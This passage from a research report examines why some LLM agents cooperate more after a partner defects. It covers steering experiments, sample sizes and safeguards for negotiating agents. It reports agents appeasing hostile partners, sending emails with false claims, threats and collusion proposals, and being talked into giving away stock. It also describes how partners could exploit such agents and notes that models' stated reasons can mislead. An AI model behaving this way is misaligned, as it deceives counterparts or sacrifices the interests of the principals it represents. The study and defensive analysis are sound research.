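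Sycophancy also consists of several tendencies. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. In three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, steering one of these behaviours barely affected the other two. The directions had a similar arrangement in Llama 3.3 70B, but the researchers did not steer that model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a direction found from sycophancy on facts works for sycophancy on opinions, and the reverse. The directions carried over well in Gemma 3 12B but much less well in Llama 3.1 8B. If a direction carries over poorly from opinions to facts, it may not carry over to a matrix game at all. A failed steering experiment would then be weak evidence against appeasement.

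Researchers could get a more suitable direction from negotiations by comparing a model's activations when it yields to an angry partner with those when it refuses. They could then compare the effect of this direction with that of one for peacemaking. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made directions for different roles and found that steering models towards critical roles reduced sycophancy. The same collection includes a peace-keeper role. If steering towards that role increased the inversion and steering along a sycophancy direction did not, calming would be the better explanation.

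In Llama 3 8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found one direction in the model's activations that could move it from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. This doesn't show that the direction normally drives the choice, because pushing hard enough on such a direction would change the behaviour of almost any model. A better test is to hold the activation along that direction at the same value after the partner cooperates and after it defects. If the difference in the model's behaviour then disappears, the direction was carrying the partner's influence.

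### Why written reasons are weak evidence

Reading what models write before they choose would be much easier than running experiments. Affonso's dataset has 545,691 such passages, and a sentence about calming a feud or pleasing an angry partner seems to show directly which explanation is right.

Asking a model to write out its reasons can change its choice. In the experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in almost none when it first reasoned step by step. The written reasons therefore explain at most how the model behaves when it reasons first. The prompt also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, which gave the model an argument to repeat.

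A model's text alone can give the wrong idea of what steering has done, because its words and choices can change in opposite directions. When Sun and Zhang steered their model towards forgiveness, another model rated its answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in games about trust, punishment and choosing a partner. In the trust game, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around $30.

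A stated reason can also fit several explanations. "Cooperating now could repair our relationship" might come from a model that is calming a conflict, placating its partner or writing what a forgiving character would say. To test whether the reason affects the move, researchers can let the model write its reasoning, replace the sentence about repair with one about points, and ask for the move again. If the move stays the same in most cases, the sentence about repair probably didn't determine it.

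### How many games it takes

Small gaps need large experiments. Suppose the true rates are those of Llama 3.3 70B in Affonso's study, 14.3% after cooperation and 22.2% after defection. The number of independent responses needed for each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × 0.295 / 0.0062, or about 370.

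With one scored response per game, that means 370 games to test responses to cooperation and 370 to test responses to defection. Scoring all nine responses in a ten-round game could cut the total from 740 games to just over 80. That assumes nine responses from one game are as informative as nine from separate games, which is optimistic because Han and colleagues found strong links between rounds of the same game. An analysis of the shorter design should therefore resample whole games, as theirs did.

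Showing that a manipulation removes the gap takes more games. Researchers have to compare the gaps in the two conditions directly, because a real gap could fail to show up in one of them by chance. Each gap has its own sampling error, which doubles the number of games needed per cell to about 740, or nearly 3,000 across the four cells. If the manipulation only halves the gap, each cell needs about 3,000 games.

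Testing many manipulations at once requires even larger samples, since some will seem to work by chance. With a standard correction for six comparisons, the basic sample size rises from 370 to about 570.

Some of the other inverted models could be studied with fewer games. Detecting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 34-point gap after its own defections would take at most about 30 games per condition, and detecting Qwen3 235B's 18-point gap after its own cooperation would take at most about 120. For models with public weights, researchers can also read the probability of each move instead of sampling moves one at a time. This removes much of the noise but works only when the model answers without reasoning first.

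### Reading a set of results

The following results are invented. Each rate comes from 3,000 games with one scored response per game, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 2 points for each index and 3 points for the difference between two indices.

| Condition | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare payoffs, random partner | 15% | 23% | −8 |
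| Coin chooses for the partner | 15% | 16% | −1 |
| Angry message with the defection | 15% | 28% | −13 |
| Partner apologises for a slip | 15% | 19% | −4 |
| Sycophancy direction weakened | 15% | 19% | −4 |
| Apology and weakened direction together | 15% | 19% | −4 |
| Revenge story | 10% | 18% | −8 |
| Base model, bare payoffs | 42% | 43% | −1 |

The first row rules out pooling, reactive partners and schedules, since none of them can produce its 8-point gap. The coin removes nearly all of the gap, so the model is reacting to a defection that someone chose. The revenge story lowers cooperation by 5 points in both columns but doesn't change the index, so it affects how much the model cooperates but not how it responds to its partner. This counts against the story view. The base model shows no clear inversion, which points to post-training as the source.

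That leaves appeasement and calming, and the results suggest that both contribute to the gap. An apology removes the partner's displeasure and halves the gap. Weakening the sycophancy direction also halves it. If the two changes acted on different causes, combining them should have removed the gap entirely. The gap stays at −4 with both, so they probably remove the same half, which would be the part caused by appeasement. The other half persists when nobody is displeased but disappears when the choice is made by coin flip, as the calming explanation predicts.

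The effects of separate causes don't always add up. If appeasement and calming were each enough to produce the full inversion, removing either one alone would change nothing, so both would look irrelevant. Only removing both would reveal their role. Researchers should therefore test some combinations even when a single change seems to have no effect.

The two rates can also change the diagnosis even when the index stays the same. In this example, the model cooperates about 15% of the time when a coin decides, and a chosen defection raises that to 23%. If both coin rows had been 23% instead, the inversion would come from a drop after the partner chose to cooperate, and the model would be exploiting friendly partners. Neither appeasement nor calming explains that, so researchers would need to re-examine the model's expectations and its reading of the payoffs.

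## What each explanation implies for agents that negotiate

An agent that responds backwards gives its partner a reason to be hostile. That reason is weak at the rates measured so far, and a partner gains much more from the agent's general failure to reward cooperation than from the inversion. It is also uncertain whether an agent with a negative index in a matrix game concedes more to hard bargainers, because bargaining studies have not yet compared the two. The explanations still matter to anyone who deploys such an agent, because who could take advantage of it and which safeguard would work depend on which explanation is correct.

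### What a partner gains by defecting

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent that cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperates and *q* after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages 3*p* points a round, and one that always defects averages 1 + 4*q*, as it would against a player that forgives at rate *q*. Steady cooperation is therefore the better policy for the partner only if

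3*p* > 1 + 4*q*

The table applies this to some of the rates that Affonso measured. Those rates pool several games, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Agent | Partner's points per round if it always cooperates | If it always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| Agent with Llama's average rate, whatever its partner does | 0.58 | 1.77 |

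The agent in the last row cooperates 19.3% of the time, which is Llama's overall rate after the first round. Because of the inversion, a defector earns only about 0.12 more points a round against Llama than against this agent, and a cooperator earns about 0.15 fewer. Llama's partner gains 1.46 points a round by defecting instead of cooperating, and would still gain 1.19 without the inversion.

As Affonso warns, any counterpart could exploit Llama by defecting to get cooperation, but it wouldn't have to learn about the inversion first. Defecting is also the better steady policy against DeepSeek R1, which has a clearly positive index, and against every agent that ignores its partner. If an agent of the latter kind cooperates with probability *p*, steady cooperation scores an average of 3*p* per round against it, while steady defection scores 1 + 4*p*, which is always higher. To make steady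 cooperation worthwhile, an agent has to cooperate after more than a third of its partner's cooperative moves, even if it never cooperates after a defection.

The main danger for the principal is that a friendly partner turns hostile. With Llama's rates, the principal earns 4.71 points a round from a steady cooperator and 0.78 from a steady defector. An agent that never yielded would earn 1 point a round from the defector, only 0.22 more. If the cooperator became a steady defector, the principal would lose almost 4 points a round.

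The partner would also have to know how the agent's prompt is written. If Llama played a long game by the rule from Pal and colleagues' single-round trials, a partner who always cooperated would earn 3 points a round, and one who always defected would earn about 2.72. The same model would then slightly reward cooperation.

Detecting a gap of 8 percentage points takes hundreds of observations. Someone who haggles with an agent once could not detect it, but an airline or a large retailer could if it negotiated with the same model thousands of times.

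### What bargaining studies add

Matrix games may be a poor guide to bargaining. In Affonso's bargaining games, models' average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total and had little to do with how often the models cooperated in matrix games. This comparison used overall cooperation, not the reciprocity index, so inverted models might still yield to hard bargainers, but their index isn't enough to assume they will.

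*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a bargaining study of one of the inverted models, Qwen3 235B. Copies of the model negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the deals from 0, where an agent would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal outcome.

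Knowing what the buyer wanted made the seller worse off. The seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers' reasoning showed that they understood the buyer's priorities, but they made concessions on them without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

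This is unprofitable generosity, but it isn't inversion, because Cosentino and colleagues did not vary how hard the other side pushed. The buyers ran on the same model as the sellers, but they tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. A general inclination to yield should have affected both roles.

In a larger study, agents gave the stronger side less than theory predicts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew how much demand to expect and the seller did not. Each agent's prompt stated how much delay would cost each side, and in theory the side with the lower cost should get most of the gains. When the seller had the lower cost, the theory gave the buyer about 13%, but buyers got 40%. When the buyer had the lower cost, buyers got 71% instead of 91%. Being able to wait is different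 from being hostile, but agents that give way too easily to strength should have given the stronger side more than the theory predicts.

Agents can also make money-losing deals without any pressure. Liang and Xu told agents not to accept such contracts, but the weakest group of models still produced them in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

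*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of pressure. It covers 17 open-weight models and the same seven tactics as Liu's study of agents representing consumers. Agents breached a duty to their principal more often when the counterpart made very low offers (by 6 percentage points) or refused to change its position (by 3 points) than when it cooperated. Inversion predicts increases, but these are small. Very low offers also make a breach easier to commit, since accepting one may break the principal's limit.

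Models varied a lot in how they handled a counterpart that refused to move. The rate at which Qwen3.5 27B served its principal faithfully and successfully fell from 59% to 23%, while the rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 40% to 44%. A drop may have happened because the agent failed to get a deal, not because it gave too much away.

People who keep asking can do well against language models. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites one study in which people exploited models through persistence and adversarial prompts, and another in which models conceded on trades where a person would have held out. In a real case, described in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026), journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. However, friendly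 persistence may work just as well as hostile persistence, and only a difference between the two would count as inversion.

When agents deal with each other over a longer period, they tend to reciprocate bad conduct. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that the sender made a false claim, manipulated, threatened or proposed collusion. If one of the last five emails from a counterpart was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. That would raise a 12% chance of a misaligned reply to about 18%.

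This is ordinary reciprocity, at least in words. An agent could answer a threat with a lie and still concede on price, which the email measure would not show. The 13 models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they did not include the Llama and Qwen models that responded backwards in games.

Researchers could run a more direct test on existing negotiations, if they have the offers, by calculating how each agent's concessions depended on its partner's previous concession. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. *PieArena* (2026), which reports that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students, collected over 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 sessions with people. In December 2026, Yale highlighted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading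 models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale did not name the models or say which did best in its announcement.

### If the inversion is an artefact

If the negative index comes from pooled games or a fixed schedule, no partner can exploit it by becoming hostile at the right moment. A partner could still do well by defecting all the time, but only because the agent responds so little to what its partner does.

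The larger risk is that the principal acts on a misleading score. A company might reject a usable model, or tell the agent to be tougher with hostile partners. That instruction wouldn't fix an agent whose real problem is that it doesn't reward cooperation.

The right safeguard is a better audit, because a single bargaining score can easily be misleading. When Liang and Xu had copies of Qwen3-Max negotiate with each other, the buyer took 91% of the gains. This could mean that the model is a tough buyer, a soft seller or both. Against the leading models from OpenAI and Google, it took about 60% of the gains as a buyer but only 27% as a seller. The buyer's 91% share therefore seems to come mostly from the model being a soft seller.

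An audit for inversion could have the agent sell to two scripted buyers who end with the same final offer. One would raise its offer in small steps, and the other would keep its opening offer until the last round. An agent that concedes more to the second buyer before the final offer is responding backwards. The audit should use the agent's actual prompt and the kinds of counterpart the agent will meet. It also needs repeating after each model update, because Liang and Xu expect the exact shares and rankings they measured to change with new versions.

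In a situation like Chicken, where someone has to give way, a negative score may be a sign of good play, so it doesn't always need to be fixed.

### If the agent is appeasing its partner

An agent that appeases would be the easiest to exploit, because a partner could get concessions just by sounding displeased, without defecting, walking away or building up a history with the agent. The partner would lose nothing by sending angry messages, and a program could send thousands of them.

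Conceding to a displeased partner can still be useful. A shop may prefer to refund an annoyed regular customer even when its rules don't require it, and a seller with no other buyer may be right to concede to save a failing deal. A soothing tone may also help without any concession. Liang and Xu note that warm language influenced outcomes in the large competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran. A principal would therefore want the agent to keep its warm tone but not be free to make concessions just to placate a partner.

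A price limit set outside the model gives some protection. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. A simple program that checked every offer against that limit before sending it would have blocked the purchase.

However, an agent with a limit still rewards hostility, even though the limit caps the loss. Take the seller from earlier in this report who drops the price by £10 when the buyer concedes nothing, but by only £2 when the buyer comes up by £10. Suppose the seller's agent starts at £300, the buyer starts at £220, and the principal will accept as little as £240.

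| Rule outside the model | Friendly buyer pays | Buyer who refuses to move pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | about £287 | £220 |
| Limit price of £240 | about £287 | £240 |
| Limit price, and at most £20 of concessions that the buyer has not matched | about £287 | £280, or there is no deal |

With only the limit price, the stubborn buyer still pays £47 less than the friendly one. The concession schedule in the last row reduces this difference to £7, but it also makes the seller lose some good deals, for instance with a buyer who really can't pay more than £250.

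The details of the schedule matter. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a program kept agents within a price band and let them move their offers in only one direction. The one-way rule prevents an agent from retracting an offer, but it doesn't limit how quickly the agent concedes, and it makes any concession given under pressure permanent.

Instructions in the prompt are a weaker remedy. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to name something they wanted in return before making each concession. The deals became no more efficient, and among agents that knew each other's preferences, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The agents could state a sensible exchange but did not follow it through over several rounds.

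Another option is to keep the partner's words away from the part of the system that sets the price. One model could read the messages and write polite replies while another received only the numbers. When Liang and Xu removed messages altogether, the agreement rate fell modestly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, as did the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved, from 95.4% to 92.8%. GPT-5 mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%, but five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they split the gains. The agents' partners in that study weren't angry, so the benefit could be larger with partners who are.

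Having the agent consult its principal before a large concession may also help, since Pan and colleagues found that agents conceded in smaller steps when a simulated user took part. Consultation would add little protection if the principal approved everything.

### Threats and surrogate goals

A limit price creates a new problem when the partner makes threats, because an agent that can't give in may provoke the partner into carrying them out. Surrogate goals are meant to make the threats less harmful if that happens. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she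 goes ahead, Bob loses nothing.

The benefit depends on how often the agent refuses. Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $60 and the advertisements would cost him $100. If the agent gives in with probability *g*, and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses, Bob's average loss is

60*g* + 100(1 − *g*)

If the agent has a surrogate goal and Alice switches to the harmless threat, the second term disappears. The average loss then falls from $64 to $54 for an agent that gives in 90% of the time, and from $88 to $18 for one that gives in 30% of the time. Surrogate goals therefore do little for an agent that nearly always gives in, and they do nothing to discourage Alice from making threats. They work better with a limit price, which makes refusals more common.

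The agent also has to recognise which threats the surrogate goal covers. A model that gives in even to pointless threats could treat anything its partner mentions as a reason to yield. Oesterheld and colleagues tested a three-step method that could help. The model first decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model uses a second prompt to translate it into the ordinary threat it replaces. The model then responds to the translation under a third prompt, which doesn't mention surrogate goals.

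On their 101 scenarios, the three-step method and additional training both came much closer to the responses to ordinary threats than a prompt instruction did. The three-step method had the fewest side effects in other situations. But surrogate goals also have to be credible. Alice has no reason to burn money unless she believes that Bob's agent cares about it, and the basic version leaves her indifferent between the two threats. Bob could make the harmless threat more attractive by having his agent give in slightly less often to the harmful one, but this risks more harm from people who ignore the surrogate goal.

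### If the agent is calming a conflict

Partners can exploit an agent that tries to calm conflicts by starting them on purpose. A supplier could deliver late, complain loudly about the agent's response and then accept a discount as a peace offering. The supplier only has to make the dispute look likely to get worse, whereas a partner who exploits appeasement has to seem personally displeased.

The same behaviour is valuable when the harm was an accident, as with generous tit-for-tat. Accidents may be common between agents. About 65% of the misaligned emails that Li and colleagues found contained false factual claims. The sender's reasoning was recorded for 218 misaligned emails, and it confirmed a bad intention in only 33. The records were summaries and probably missed some intentions, but many of the other emails could have been mistakes. Since agents also tended to answer bad conduct with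 bad conduct, a few mistakes could start a long quarrel, and an agent that calmed things down would save both sides money.

Binding contracts fit this explanation well because they let the agent be conciliatory without giving up its principal's rights. Suppose a contract makes each player pay a penalty of *f* points for every defection. Steady defection then earns the partner 1 + 4*q* − *f*, so cooperation is the better steady policy if

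*f* > 1 + 4*q* − 3*p*

With Llama's rates, the penalty must exceed 1.46 points. If the penalty is applied automatically, the agent can apologise, explain and keep working with the partner, but it can't waive the penalty to avoid conflict.

The same contract would also penalise Llama's principal, because the model defected in 86% of rounds after its partner cooperated. A contract is therefore useful only if the agent keeps to it too. An agent acting to avoid conflict should do so easily, so frequent breaches against cooperative partners would be further evidence against the calming explanation.

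A contract also can't deter hard bargaining before it is signed. At that stage, the principal still needs a limit price or a concession schedule. After signing, a neutral third party can help the two sides improve the deal without reopening all of it.

Yang and Nyarko tested this with people who negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some pairs reached a deal, a language model interviewed each side in private and proposed a new version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. The experiment had 344 participants, and those offered a new version adopted it 87% of the time. Participants with the model's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the participants had not thought of.

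A calming model may be better at this role than at representing one side, because it doesn't have to bargain with anyone here. But the safeguard worked because people decided whether to accept. If an agent that yields under pressure had made that decision, a hostile partner could have pushed it into a worse deal after the first one was settled.

### If the agent is continuing a story

On the story view, whoever describes the situation has power over the agent. A buyer could sway it without making a better offer, by presenting a simple sale as a story of betrayal and forgiveness. A trading platform could influence thousands of deals through the wording of its standard messages. A principal could also benefit by finding a description that reliably produces firm but fair bargaining, although the partner could introduce a different one in its next message.

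The natural safeguard is to test the agent with many wordings. If it responds backwards in a share *f* of them, the chance that *n* randomly chosen wordings include at least one such case is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

Testers need 29 wordings to have a 95% chance of including at least one that produces a problem found in 10% of wordings, and 59 if the problem appears in 5%. They also need enough games with each wording to detect the gap. A gap of 34 points, like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's after its own defections, would take about 60 games per wording, or about 1,740 games for 29 wordings. A gap as small as Llama's would take more than 21,000.

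Passing the test would mainly protect an agent against ordinary variation in wording, because a partner who wants to exploit the agent will look for the wording it handles worst. Converting all offers into a fixed format before the agent sees them would prevent much of this, but a partner can still mislead the agent with the numbers. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much the two sides cared about price.

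Evidence on how much wording matters in realistic trading is mixed. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a market in which Claude agents swapped books for the company's employees. It reports that in reruns with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A principal with an inverted agent might therefore improve its results more by changing the model than by rewriting the prompt.

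By contrast, Liang and Xu could use the numbers for patience in the agents' prompts to explain most of the predictable variation in how the agents divided the gains. But these numbers changed what each side stood to lose by waiting, so the agents had a reason to respond to them. A story that changed agents' behaviour without changing the stakes would be more worrying.

A principal can also adjust an agent's patience by telling it that delay costs more or less than it really does. When delay cost little, all nine models did best on average as sellers if their prompts stated the true cost, but five of the nine did better as buyers if their prompts made them less patient than their principal. A company should therefore test this setting for each model and role instead of assuming that a more patient agent always gets a better deal.

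### What developers and deployers do now

Companies and individuals already use agents to negotiate. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage purchasing negotiations for large buyers such as Boeing and BP. On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace, an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), companies still have to work out how much authority to give this software.

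Commercial purchasing systems usually check a language model's decisions against approval rules and cost databases, pass difficult cases to people, and require human sign-off. Pactum and Arkestro also give their agents permitted ranges and fallback rules. Liang and Xu recommend also limiting the number of rounds, and they consider automatic profit checks essential for weaker models.

These controls would catch a disastrous contract, but they could easily miss inversion. An agent allowed to accept price increases of up to 10% could give rude suppliers 9% and polite ones 2% without breaking any rule.

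 A company would notice the pattern only by comparing the terms that each partner received with how that partner had behaved.

Anthropic has been testing agents in small markets. In *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for employees in San Francisco in December 2025, with $100 each to spend, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. In a later book market, each agent learned about the person it represented from a chat of about five minutes, and its ranking of ten books then agreed with that person's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. These were friendly exchanges between colleagues, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would treat a hostile partner.

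*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should represent people in negotiations. The report cites two people with knowledge of the matter, who said the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) similarly describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the opponent. An inverted agent would do neither, because it is softest with the partners who push hardest and toughest on those who cooperate.
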